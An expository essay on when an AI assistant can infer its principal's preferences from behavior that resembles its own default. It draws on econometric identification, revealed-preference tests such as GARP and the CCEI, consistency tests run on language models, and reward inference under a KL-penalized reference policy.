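# When a principal's preferences can be identified from behavior that resembles an AI's default

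## What it means to identify a preference from behavior

An AI system that acts for a particular person needs some idea of what that person wants, which it can get partly by watching what the person does. Economists have long used a similar method, called revealed preference, in which they observe what people buy and infer the tastes that could explain the purchases. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the corresponding field in machine learning, start with a record of someone's actions and look for a reward function (a numerical score of outcomes) that those actions would maximize. In both fields, different preferences can lead to the same behavior, and then no analysis of that behavior can tell them apart. This problem is easy to overlook when the person mostly does what the AI would have done anyway, because nothing seems to go wrong.

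An assistant schedules meetings for its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Its default, meaning what it does when it has no information about that person, is to book mornings. The principal booked two hundred meetings over the past year, all of them also before noon. Each of these bookings is a demonstration, a recorded choice that the assistant can use as evidence of what the principal wants.

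At least four explanations fit the record. The principal may prefer morning meetings, as the assistant does. The principal may not care about the hour and may schedule mornings out of habit. The calendar program may list a morning slot first, and the principal may accept whichever slot is at the top, even if it were 3 p.m. Or the principal may have taught a course every afternoon, so meetings had to be in the morning even if the principal preferred afternoons.

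The assistant can ignore the difference while the course runs, but it matters once the course ends and a colleague abroad proposes 3 p.m. The assistant should push back if the principal likes mornings, but doing so would waste everyone's time if the principal is indifferent. A principal who accepts whatever comes first will take either 3 p.m. or 9 a.m., whichever the assistant offers, so each new booking only repeats the assistant's own choice, and a mild wish for afternoons could go unnoticed for years. If afternoons were never free, the assistant has no evidence about them and would do best to ask. A year of perfect agreement doesn't help distinguish these cases, because an assistant that ignored the principal would have agreed just as often.

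The econometrician Charles Manski (2006) describes a close parallel in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors sees a person and a mirror image move together. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might respond to something else. The observer can't settle this by watching more movements without knowing some optics.

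### Equivalent explanations

Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the problem an early general form. A structure, in their sense, is a complete account of how the observations come about, and it generates exactly one probability distribution over them. For the calendar it would include the principal's preference, the principal's way of breaking ties, the free slots and the order in which the program lists them. A model is the set of structures that the investigator is prepared to consider. Two structures S and S* are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution H of the observed data y:

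H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y.

A model identifies a feature of a structure if that feature has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model. The explanations of the morning bookings are equivalent given last year's calendar, but they allow different rankings of morning and afternoon, so the calendar does not identify the ranking.

In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen econometric terms built on the word "identification", Lewbel (2018) puts the same idea as a question. If we knew everything that unlimited amounts of our kind of data could show, would we know the thing we are after? The answer depends on the kind of data. In Lewbel's example, a researcher who repeats an experiment endlessly can learn how the outcome behaves at every temperature the researcher can set, but not at a million degrees. Similarly, the principal's calendar doesn't include free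 afternoons, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show what happens when afternoons are free.

A small sample is a separate problem from identification, and more data reduces it. Suppose the principal booked mornings for nine of ten meetings. If the bookings are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run share of mornings runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. With 900 mornings in 1,000 meetings, it narrows to between 88 and 92 percent, and more bookings would narrow it further. But even knowing that the long-run share is exactly 90 percent would not show whether the principal prefers mornings or has few free afternoons, and more bookings under the same conditions would not help. Manski came to regard identification as the more fundamental of the two problems for the social sciences.

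An investigator can at least find out when the data do not identify the quantity of interest. Koopmans and Reiersøl consider a straight line relating two quantities, both measured with error. If the quantities and the errors are all normally distributed, any slope is compatible with the measurements, provided the investigator adjusts the assumed variances to match. If the underlying quantities are not normally distributed, the measurements determine the slope. The investigator can tell which case applies from the distribution of the measurements. Similarly, the assistant can work out from the free slots listed in the calendar that it cannot determine the ranking.

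### Narrowing a preference without fixing it

Identification can also be partial. In Lewbel's example, we know only that people spend 30 percent of their budget on food, and we want to know what share they spend on clothing. That share must be between zero and 70 percent. The data partially identify it because they narrow it to a set of possible values, called the identified set, but not to a single value.

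The same can happen with the meetings. Let *d* be the extra minutes of travel that the principal would accept to have a meeting in the morning instead of the afternoon. *d* is negative if the principal prefers afternoons. What the assistant can conclude about *d* depends on the circumstances of the bookings.

| Circumstances of the booking | What it implies about *d* |
|---|---|
| Both slots free, equal travel, principal picks the morning | *d* ≥ 0 |
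| Morning slot already filled in, changing it is as much trouble as 5 minutes' travel, principal leaves it | *d* ≥ −5 |
| No free afternoon | nothing |
| Both slots free, principal travels 15 extra minutes for one morning meeting and refuses 40 for another | 15 ≤ *d* ≤ 40 |

Even the free and costless choice is consistent with *d* = 0, so the principal may be indifferent. As Manski points out, a choice shows only that the person likes the chosen action at least as well as the other feasible ones. It doesn't show how the person ranks the others. If the principal's tastes don't change, ten thousand bookings in the circumstances of any one row yield the same set as a single booking. To shrink the set, the assistant needs bookings in different circumstances, which it may be able to arrange. Measuring how far the principal departs from a reference policy, a probability distribution that represents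 default behavior, would not help because this calendar shows no departure.

The other way to shrink the set is to assume more. Suppose the assistant assumes that an indifferent principal picks slots as if by tossing a fair coin. If afternoons were also free, choosing two hundred mornings in a row would then practically rule out indifference. But that inference depends on the coin-toss assumption, which fails if an indifferent principal chooses mornings out of habit. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" says that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. In 1950, Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against choosing a model because it identifies what the researcher cares about.

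Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. So even if "the principal likes mornings" looks like the simplest explanation, that may not be a reason to believe it. Manski also asks whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions, a question he thinks philosophers of science have not addressed. For the assistant it probably doesn't, because the principal can answer a question about one afternoon in a few seconds, while a wrong guess could shape the calendar for a long time.

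### Which assumptions the data can test

An assumption is testable if some possible data would conflict with it. Koopmans and Reiersøl require that adding the assumption to a model rule out some distribution of observations that the model would otherwise allow. "The principal has a fixed strict ranking of time slots" is testable if the slots on offer vary enough, because someone who picks 9 over 11, 11 over 2 and 2 over 9 has no such ranking. "The principal maximizes some utility function" is not testable if any utility function is allowed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function would rank apples above oranges, but a degenerate one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well. Testing utility maximization therefore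 requires restricting the utility function, for instance by assuming that more is better. For shoppers who face varying prices, Afriat's theorem then states exactly which purchases are consistent with maximizing such a function.

A principal whose choices never contradict each other passes a test of consistency, but those choices may still leave most of the principal's ranking undetermined. Conversely, an assumption can produce a unique answer even though the data cannot test the assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a common assumption that the researcher already knows the reward of one particular action in every situation. This leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are free choice probabilities, so the researcher can solve for all of them and fit the observed behavior perfectly. The fit is perfect even if the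 assumed reward is wrong, but the other rewards will then be wrong too, and predictions for new conditions may also be wrong.

### Which features of a preference behavior can fix

Even ideal data on choices never single out one utility function. One function might score a 9 a.m. meeting at 3, 11 a.m. at 2 and 2 p.m. at 1, while another scores them 100, 2 and 1. A principal would make the same choice from every menu whether maximizing the first set of scores, the second, or any other set in the same order. Lewbel notes that consumer demand can therefore determine indifference curves, the sets of bundles that a person likes equally, but not the level of satisfaction of each curve.

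It is usually more useful to ask whether behavior identifies a particular feature of a preference than whether it identifies the whole preference. For example, choices from varied menus can identify the ranking of the three slots.

Intensity, such as how much better 9 a.m. is than 11, is harder to identify and generally requires an assumption about something other than the ranking. A popular assumption concerns noise. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, a person's choices look partly random to an observer, and the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their values divided by the scale of the noise. A principal who chooses 9 a.m. three times as often as 11 would then value it more by log 3, or about 1.1 units of noise. Doubling both the values and the scale of the noise leaves the odds unchanged, as does adding a constant to every value.

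Trade-off rates are often easier to identify than intensities because the data can supply the unit. In the travel example, *d* came out in minutes, whatever numbers one assigns to satisfaction. Lewbel makes the point with surveys that ask whether people would pay a given price for a product. In many models the researcher can set the scale of the coefficients arbitrarily without loss, but here an arbitrary scale would give the wrong average willingness to pay. The price in dollars provides the right scale.

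Often, though, nobody needs the preference for its own sake. The assistant needs to know what to book. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact condition for when ambiguity about a reward function is harmless. Write *f*(R) for the data that a reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and *g*(R) for whatever we want to compute from it, such as the best action in some environment. The data are good enough for the purpose if

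*f*(R′) = *f*(R) implies *g*(R′) = *g*(R)

for every pair of reward functions. Booking next week's meetings while the course is still running meets the condition, since every candidate preference gives the same answer, and copying past bookings would do equally well. Booking them after the course ends does not.

Rawat and Rust make the same point about changed environments in general: rewards that explain the same past behavior can imply different behavior once actions have different consequences, although some predictions survive the ambiguity. They also describe the case of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and co-authors estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and computed what would happen under other rates. Such a prediction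 can be useful, but with so little variation in the data, it depends on assumptions about the form of the preferences. A similar limit applies when developers train a language model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only over the range of comparisons that the data cover.

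### Preferences and values

A more basic objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. They call preference a "thin" concept. It orders two options but leaves out why one is better, and the word can refer to a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and an AI that does not know the reasons will generalize badly. Suppose one principal prefers mornings because they think best then, and another because they collect a child from school at three. Their choices may match during term and differ in the school holidays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values cannot be compared, so a person may neither prefer one option nor like the two equally. This can look like indifference from outside, but a small bonus added to one option would decide the choice for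 an indifferent person and might not for someone who cannot compare the options.

Alignment researchers have mostly not drawn these distinctions, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in and 87 percent relied on some form of utility maximization. The overall tendency is hard to doubt, but the exact figures deserve some caution. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models from human feedback, which favors preference-based methods. The annotators also agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is not far above chance.

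The objection limits what a result about choices can establish. If the assistant learns that *d* lies between 15 and 40, it has learned something about which meetings the principal would pick. It needs separate support to conclude that those meetings are good for the principal, or that the principal would endorse the pattern on reflection. But the objection doesn't solve the identification problem. If reasons and values underlie preferences, then more structures are consistent with the same two hundred bookings, and choices alone will distinguish among them less well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions may carry too little information about a person's values, and they suggest drawing on what language models have learned from human text about the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest".

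## Testing choices for consistency and recovering preferences from them

Before trying to infer a preference from a record of choices, one can check whether any preference would fit it. Economists have a complete test for this when the choices are purchases at known prices, and they can also work out how closely the purchases narrow down the buyer's tastes. The test needs only prices and quantities, so it works the same way on a person's shopping as on shopping an AI does by default.

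### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a principal has $12 a week for rice and beans. In the first week rice costs $1 a pound and beans cost $2 a pound, and in the second week the prices swap. The principal buys two pounds of rice and five of beans in the first week, then five pounds of rice and two of beans in the second, spending the full $12 each time.

In the first week, (5, 2) would have cost only $9. The principal could have bought it and spent the other $3 on more food, so a principal who likes more food must have strictly preferred (2, 5). But in the second week (2, 5) would have cost $9, so by the same reasoning the principal must have strictly preferred (5, 2), and no single preference fits both weeks.

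Let xₜ be the bundle that the buyer chose at time t, pₜ the prices at that time, and pₜ·x the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The buyer directly reveals a preference for xₜ over another chosen bundle xₛ if xₛ was affordable at time t, meaning that pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less. A buyer can also reveal a preference through a chain of choices. Someone who bought A when B was affordable, and B when C was affordable, indirectly reveals a preference for A over C, even if C was too expensive when they bought A.

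The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in these chains. If the choices reveal a preference for xₜ over xₛ, directly or indirectly, they must not also directly reveal a strict preference for xₛ over xₜ. With two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough to find any contradiction (Crawford and Tian, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, 2026). With three or more goods, a contradiction may appear only in a longer chain, but a computer can still find it quickly. The economist Hal Varian's method takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of purchases, or about eight million for 200 purchases (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, 2003).

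In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that utility maximization requires nothing beyond GARP. In the version that Fostel and colleagues prove, the following statements are equivalent:

- The purchases maximize some utility function under which a slightly different bundle would always be better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
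- The purchases maximize a continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good.

The formulas in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. Read uₜ as the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ as the value of an extra dollar at time t. Each inequality then limits how much better xₛ can be than xₜ: by no more than the value of the extra money it would have cost. In the rice and beans example, each week's alternative would have cost $3 less, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λs. When the inequalities do have a solution, a suitable utility function is

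U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all purchases t.

By the theorem, purchases that fit any utility function of the first kind also fit a concave one, so no finite record of purchases can refute concavity. The theorem also requires that some nearby option is always better, which excludes indifference from the start. Without this requirement, any purchases at all would be consistent with a buyer who cared about nothing. The requirement is reasonable for food, where a buyer can prefer more, but the meeting slots in the previous section don't come in larger or smaller amounts, so the assistant could not rule out an indifferent principal in this way.

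### A default that passes perfectly

If an assistant does the shopping and by default spends half the budget on each good, it buys (6, 3) in the first week and (3, 6) in the second. Each week, the other bundle would have cost $15, which is over the budget. The purchases therefore reveal no preference between the two bundles, so GARP holds trivially.

The rule would pass the consistency test at any prices and with any budget, because splitting the money equally between the two goods maximizes the product of their quantities. That product is therefore a utility function that rationalizes all of the rule's purchases. A rule that spends all the money on rice would pass too.

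Most people do not satisfy GARP perfectly. In the experimental data used in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), 154 people each chose from 50 budgets, and only 20 satisfied GARP throughout. If anything, a perfect record over 50 varied budgets is a reason to suspect that a formula produced the choices.

So a perfect score does not show whose preference, if anyone's, produced the purchases. The principal may like balanced meals, or may never have looked at what the assistant put in the basket. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe a similar problem with whole societies. If a society's combined purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function rationalizes the totals, but that function bears no relation to the individuals and supports no conclusion about what is good for them.

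A failure can be slightly more informative about who was choosing. If the principal and the assistant split the shopping, each may have chosen consistently even though the combined record is inconsistent. Crawford and Pendakur designed an algorithm that bounds the minimum number of utility functions needed to explain a set of purchases. If at least two are needed, the record did not come from a single unchanging preference. A record that needs only one could still come from two choosers whose tastes were similar enough that their purchases never conflicted.

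### How far a record is from consistency

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and most people fail, so researchers usually report how far a record is from passing. The most common measure is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It uses a fraction e between 0 and 1, and counts an alternative as affordable only if it would have cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains, or the upper limit of such values if there is no largest one.

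When the principal buys (2, 5) and then (5, 2), the bundle not chosen would each time have cost 9/12, or 0.75, of the money spent. For any e above 0.75, the two comparisons contradict each other. At 0.75 both become ties and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.75. The average CCEI in Aguiar and Kashaev's data was 0.870.

| Purchases in weeks 1 and 2 | Cost of the other week's bundle | GARP | CCEI |
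|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3), then (3, 6) | $15, then $15 | passes | 1 |
| (2, 5), then (5, 2) | $9, then $9 | fails | 0.75 |
| (2, 5), then (4, 4) | $12, then $9 | fails | 1 |

In the last row, the index is 1 even though the choices contradict each other, which is a known defect of the index. The principal could only just afford (4, 4) in the first week, so the slightest reduction in e removes that comparison.

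In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) counts at least 70 empirical papers that use the index (CCEI) and argues that its values are hard to interpret. Researchers often describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of their income. In one of his examples, scaled up to a budget of $10, a consumer buys (4, 8) at prices of 50 cents and $1, and then (10, 0) at prices of $1 and 50 cents. The CCEI is 0.8, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost $13 in total instead of $20, a saving of 35 percent.

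Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, see no difficulty in interpreting the index if it is read as approximate cost efficiency. On that reading, a CCEI of 0.8 means that there is some utility function under which the consumer could never have done better while spending 20 percent less. Echenique recommends this wording over describing the index in terms of waste, but it doesn't justify using the index to rank people. He imagines two shoppers who each switch between the same two tastes. Alice follows her usual taste in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems far more consistent, yet both score 0.8, because the index reflects the worst contradiction in a record, not how often contradictions occur. An assistant that relied on the index could mistake one careless purchase for a lasting conflict in what its principal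 wants.

Scores also depend on the budgets. In another of Echenique's examples, the same pair of tastes gives a CCEI of about 0.2 under one set of prices and no violation under another. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, though Varian once suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons".

The money pump index, an alternative to the CCEI, measures how much money a trader could extract from someone by exploiting a cycle in their choices. It is 25 percent of spending in the second row of the table and 12.5 percent in the last, so it detects the contradiction that the CCEI misses. However, it can jump when the choices change only slightly. Echenique recommends reporting several measures.

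### When a pass means little

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of consistent preferences if the choices could hardly have failed it. Suppose prices stay the same while a buyer's weekly budget rises from $12 to $15, and the buyer spends all of it each week. The second week's basket was unaffordable in the first week, so the first choice can't reveal a preference that contradicts the second, and any pair of purchases passes. A contradiction is possible only when the budgets cross, meaning that each includes bundles the other excludes. A principal whose income grows while prices hardly change could therefore pass for decades, whatever they bought.

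The test is weak in the rice and beans example, even though the two budgets cross at (4, 4). A contradiction requires the principal to buy less than four pounds of rice when rice is cheap, and less than four pounds of beans when beans are cheap. The principal could buy anywhere from 0 to 12 pounds of the cheap good, so only a third of the possible purchases qualify in each week. If the principal picked a point on each budget line at random, the chance of a contradiction would be 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the principal would pass the test eight times out of nine.

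*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this kind of calculation to Gary Becker, who in 1962 studied consumers choosing at random, and to Stephen Bronars, who in 1987 calculated how often such consumers would violate GARP. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford later proposed taking the share of people who pass and subtracting the share of all possible choices that would pass. In the rice and beans test, 8/9 of possible choices would pass, so even if everyone passes, the result is only 1 − 8/9, or 1/9.

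Observing more purchases at crossing budgets makes random choice easier to detect. If the principal faced each of the two budgets ten times and always chose at random, the chance of at least one contradiction would be about 97 percent. But the rule that splits spending equally would still pass, because no set of budgets can produce a contradiction from a rule that maximizes a utility function. The test therefore has no power against a consistent default, even when it has high power against random choice.

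One might expect a wider range of goods to make the test harder. For a fixed number of purchases, Crawford and Tian prove that it eventually has the opposite effect. Provided that price differences stay within bounds and do not fade away as goods are added, the share A of possible choices that satisfy GARP obeys

A ≥ 1 − C·exp(−cK),

where K is the number of goods, and C and c are positive constants. The share of choices that fail therefore shrinks exponentially. Any contradiction includes a step at which the buyer could afford another bundle even though prices, on average, were higher than when they bought it. That can happen only if the bundle leans heavily toward the goods that had risen least or become cheaper. When a buyer divides spending at random among many goods, it rarely leans that far.

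Most possible choices can pass the consistency test even at ordinary numbers of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian simulated purchases with price variation like that in grocery records from 2,100 Denver households. Over 90 percent of possible choices passed with nine goods and ten purchases, and 95 percent passed with 20 goods and 50 purchases. Further assumptions can make the test stricter. Almost everything passes with 24 goods and ten purchases, but at most 7 percent passes if the goods are also assumed to fall into six groups of four, with the buyer's tastes within each group independent of the other groups. A failure could then mean that the grouping was wrong, not that the buyer was inconsistent.

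### What a finite record says about tastes

A record that passes usually fits many utility functions, and Fostel and colleagues caution against reading much into the one Afriat's construction produces. If no bundle in the record was affordable when the buyer chose another, the record is compatible with every ranking of the bundles. The purchases (6, 3) and (3, 6) form such a record, with Afriat inequalities u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. With both λs equal to 1, either bundle's utility can exceed the other's by up to 3. Some utility functions that fit therefore rank (6, 3) higher, others rank (3, 6) higher, and the product of the quantities ranks them equally.

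The record still contains some information. Varian showed how to bound the indifference curve through any bundle, even one the buyer never chose, if the utility function is of the well-behaved kind in Afriat's theorem. For example, the bundle (4, 4) would have cost exactly $12 in both weeks. Suppose the principal had to give up one pound of rice from it, and we want to know how many extra pounds of beans would make up for the loss.

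Two pounds of beans are certainly enough, because the principal chose (3, 6) when (4, 4) was affordable. The lower limit depends on the prices at which the principal could have chosen (4, 4) without contradicting the record. At those prices, a pound of rice costs between half and twice as much as a pound of beans, so three pounds of rice with less than 4.5 pounds of beans would always be cheaper than (4, 4), and the principal must like it less. The compensation therefore lies between half a pound and two pounds of beans. If the principal then bought (4, 4) in a third week, when both goods cost $1 a pound and the budget was $8, the lower limit would rise to one pound. Crawford and De Rock explain that the two limits meet when prices vary enough.

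The same reasoning can be used to forecast purchases. Suppose both goods will cost $1 a pound next week and the principal will have $9 to spend. From the first two purchases alone, GARP implies that the principal will buy between three and six pounds of each. The calculation doesn't depend on who did the earlier shopping. If the assistant did it by default, the forecast describes what the assistant would buy, and the principal might want something else.

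### When more data do not help

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, show that a preference can fit a person's choices and still be far from the true one, however many choices are observed. In their setting, an experimenter repeatedly offers a person two alternatives and records the choice. The person has a continuous preference and never makes a mistake. The alternatives on offer eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible one, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of those on offer. After each answer, the experimenter picks some continuous preference that fits all the answers so far. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever the person's true preference, these estimates can converge to total indifference.

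A finite list of answers fixes the ranking only at the alternatives the experimenter asked about. Between them, a continuous utility function can still rise and fall steeply. With more answers, these swings become narrower but need not disappear. For any two alternatives x and y, there can then be one nearby pair in which the alternative close to x is preferred and another in which the alternative close to y is preferred, in which case the limit of the rankings treats x and y as equal.

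The revised paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017, revised 2020), gives a simpler example of how an error can persist. A person chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. Suppose a utility function falls from 1 to 0 as the number goes from 0 to 1/k, then climbs steadily back to 1. If the experimenter has asked only about numbers above 1/k, this function predicts every answer correctly. However many questions the experimenter asks, if none includes 0, some k is large enough that every number asked about is above 1/k. Yet every one of these functions rates 0, the person's least preferred number, as highly as 1.

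Assuming that more is better solves the problem for bundles of goods. If the true preference and all the estimates are continuous and rank a bundle with more of every good strictly higher, then any sequence of estimates that fits the choices converges to the true preference. This holds even though a choice between two bundles does not show whether the person was indifferent.

To see why, suppose the person strictly prefers x to y. By continuity, the person also prefers a bundle slightly smaller than x to one slightly larger than y. The experimenter eventually asks about such a pair, and the person picks the bundle near x. Any estimate that fits this choice and respects "more is better" must rank x above the chosen bundle and y below the rejected one, and therefore x above y. The same answer also ranks all bundles close enough to x above all those close enough to y, which rules out the swings.

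Many choices have no natural direction of improvement. Chambers and colleagues mention the assignment of pupils to schools, where assuming one would require every family to rank the schools in the same way. For more general settings they use a condition called local strictness. Whenever a person finds x at least as good as y, there must be alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y such that the person strictly prefers the one near x to the one near y. This rules out whole regions of alternatives among which the person is indifferent.

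Local strictness alone is not enough. Every utility function in the example with numbers is locally strict, and the estimates still go wrong. The set of candidate preferences must also be closed, meaning that any preference the candidates converge to is itself a candidate. In the example, they converge to a preference that ranks 0 as high as every other number, which is not locally strict, so it is not a candidate. The questions must also reach everywhere, as described above. When all of these conditions hold, either the choices eventually conflict with every candidate or the candidates that fit them converge to a single preference.

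Recovering the preference therefore depends mostly on the restriction on which preferences are possible and on the spread of the questions. An assistant that only watches its principal may have neither. The calendar in the previous section contained no free afternoons, which left a large gap in the questions. Local strictness also rules out in advance that the principal doesn't care about the hour, but the assistant needs to consider that explanation. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a version of their model in which people sometimes make mistakes. They note that if that model allowed indifference to arise with positive probability, the choices would identify the preference only partially.

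In that version, the experimenter picks the candidate that conflicts with the fewest answers, and this estimate converges to the truth if people choose what they prefer more often than not. For families of preferences that are not too rich, Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of questions needed. The bound grows with 1/r², where r is the smallest gap between how often choices agree with the person's own preference and how often they agree with a substantially different one, so a gap a tenth as large makes the bound a hundred times as high. When a principal's preference and an assistant's default rarely lead to different choices, r is small and learning may be very slow, even with well-spread questions.

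Finding a preference does not automatically give a utility function, since estimates can keep switching among the many functions that represent that preference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that finding the preference is enough to recover utility in several standard models of choice between uncertain amounts of money, where more money is always better. For instance, if a person maximizes expected utility, an experiment that recovers their preference also recovers their beliefs and their attitude to risk.

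### Using the tests on language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes applying such tests to language models, because the tests require no correct answers and no human feedback. A researcher can generate budget problems automatically, ask the model to divide the money, and compute 1 − CCEI from its answers. The result can serve as a score or as a penalty during training. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes exact ties extremely unlikely, which removes the defect in the last row of the table above. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, and wording the same problem in several ways to see whether its answers change.

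An early precedent is *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The budgets made the test demanding by Bronars's standard, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers failed it.

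Chen and colleagues also ran a second check, which simulates choosers by drawing from the subjects' choices. Between 95.4 and 99.8 percent of the simulated choosers failed with the human data, depending on the area, compared with only 7.9 to 26.3 percent with the GPT data. The method relies on differences between subjects, so the low failure rate probably means that GPT-3.5 answered much the same way from one run to the next. A program following one fixed spending rule would produce the same pattern.

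Those problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews expects the tests to be more demanding in richer settings, where researchers can collect answers from a model much more cheaply than from people. Crawford and Tian's result suggests that asking more questions would make the tests more demanding, but that adding goods could cancel the gain.

Later results are more mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models are coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that their answers also change with economically irrelevant features. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the theory was built for a single agent with an explicit budget, whereas these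 tests treat a prompt as the budget and generated text as the purchase. It isn't clear that a model is a single agent if its choices change with the role it is given in the prompt.

Even a perfect result would not show whether the model's goals are right. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict the objective, and that a fully coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals. Mazeika and co-authors found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals, although later stress tests found considerable incoherence. The penalty 1 − CCEI is zero both for an assistant that buys exactly what its principal would want at every price and for one that splits every budget equally, no matter whose money it is spending.

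## Reading preferences from departures from a reference policy

A consistency test uses only the principal's choices. An assistant can also compare those choices with what it would have done. If the assistant would book 3 p.m. for one meeting in twenty and the principal does so for three in twenty, the principal seems to like 3 p.m., even if both usually book 9 a.m. A formula used to train language models turns such differences into rewards, but the rewards depend on what behavior we assume the principal started from.

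### Trading reward against departure

Suppose an agent in some situation takes action y with probability π(y), while a reference policy π₀, which represents default behavior, takes it with probability π₀(y). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the agent departs from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The agent earns a reward r(y) but pays for departing from the reference, so it maximizes

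Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β > 0 is the price of departure. Developers use this objective when they train a language model against a learned reward. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

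β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The agent can't change the first term. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π*. The unique best policy is therefore π*, which gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If one action's reward exceeds another's by β, the agent's odds of choosing it over the other are e (about 2.7) times the reference odds.

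### From behavior back to rewards

An observer who sees the behavior can run the formula backwards:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every action in the situation, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one action's reward from another's. The difference between two actions' rewards is β times the difference between their log-ratios.

Suppose the principal's afternoon course has ended and all slots are now free. The assistant's default and the principal's long-run behavior are as follows, with β = 1.

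| Slot | Assistant's default | Principal | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 11 a.m. | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.1 |
| 3 p.m. | 0.05 | 0.15 | +1.1 |

The principal's most common action, booking 9 a.m., matches the default exactly, but the rare actions imply that the principal values 3 p.m. above 9 a.m. by 1.1 and above 11 a.m. by 2.2. The noise model from the first section reads values directly from the odds. Because the principal books 9 a.m. more than five times as often as 3 p.m., that model would rank 9 a.m. first, 1.7 above 3 p.m. It is the special case in which the reference policy gives every slot the same probability, so the ranking inferred from the same bookings depends on the reference policy.

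Even with the right reference policy, behavior determines the rewards in each situation only up to an added constant, as in the noise model. The constant can differ between situations, so the assistant can't learn from the bookings whether the principal cares more about Monday's meetings than Tuesday's. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, derives this limit and adds that if actions have later consequences, behavior determines only the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A later section covers rewards over many steps.

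If the assistant doesn't know β, it also can't determine the scale of the rewards. With β = 10, the gap between 3 p.m. and 11 a.m. would be 22 instead of 2.2. A principal who cares a lot but finds it hard to depart from the default behaves just like one who cares little and departs easily. But the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps don't depend on β.

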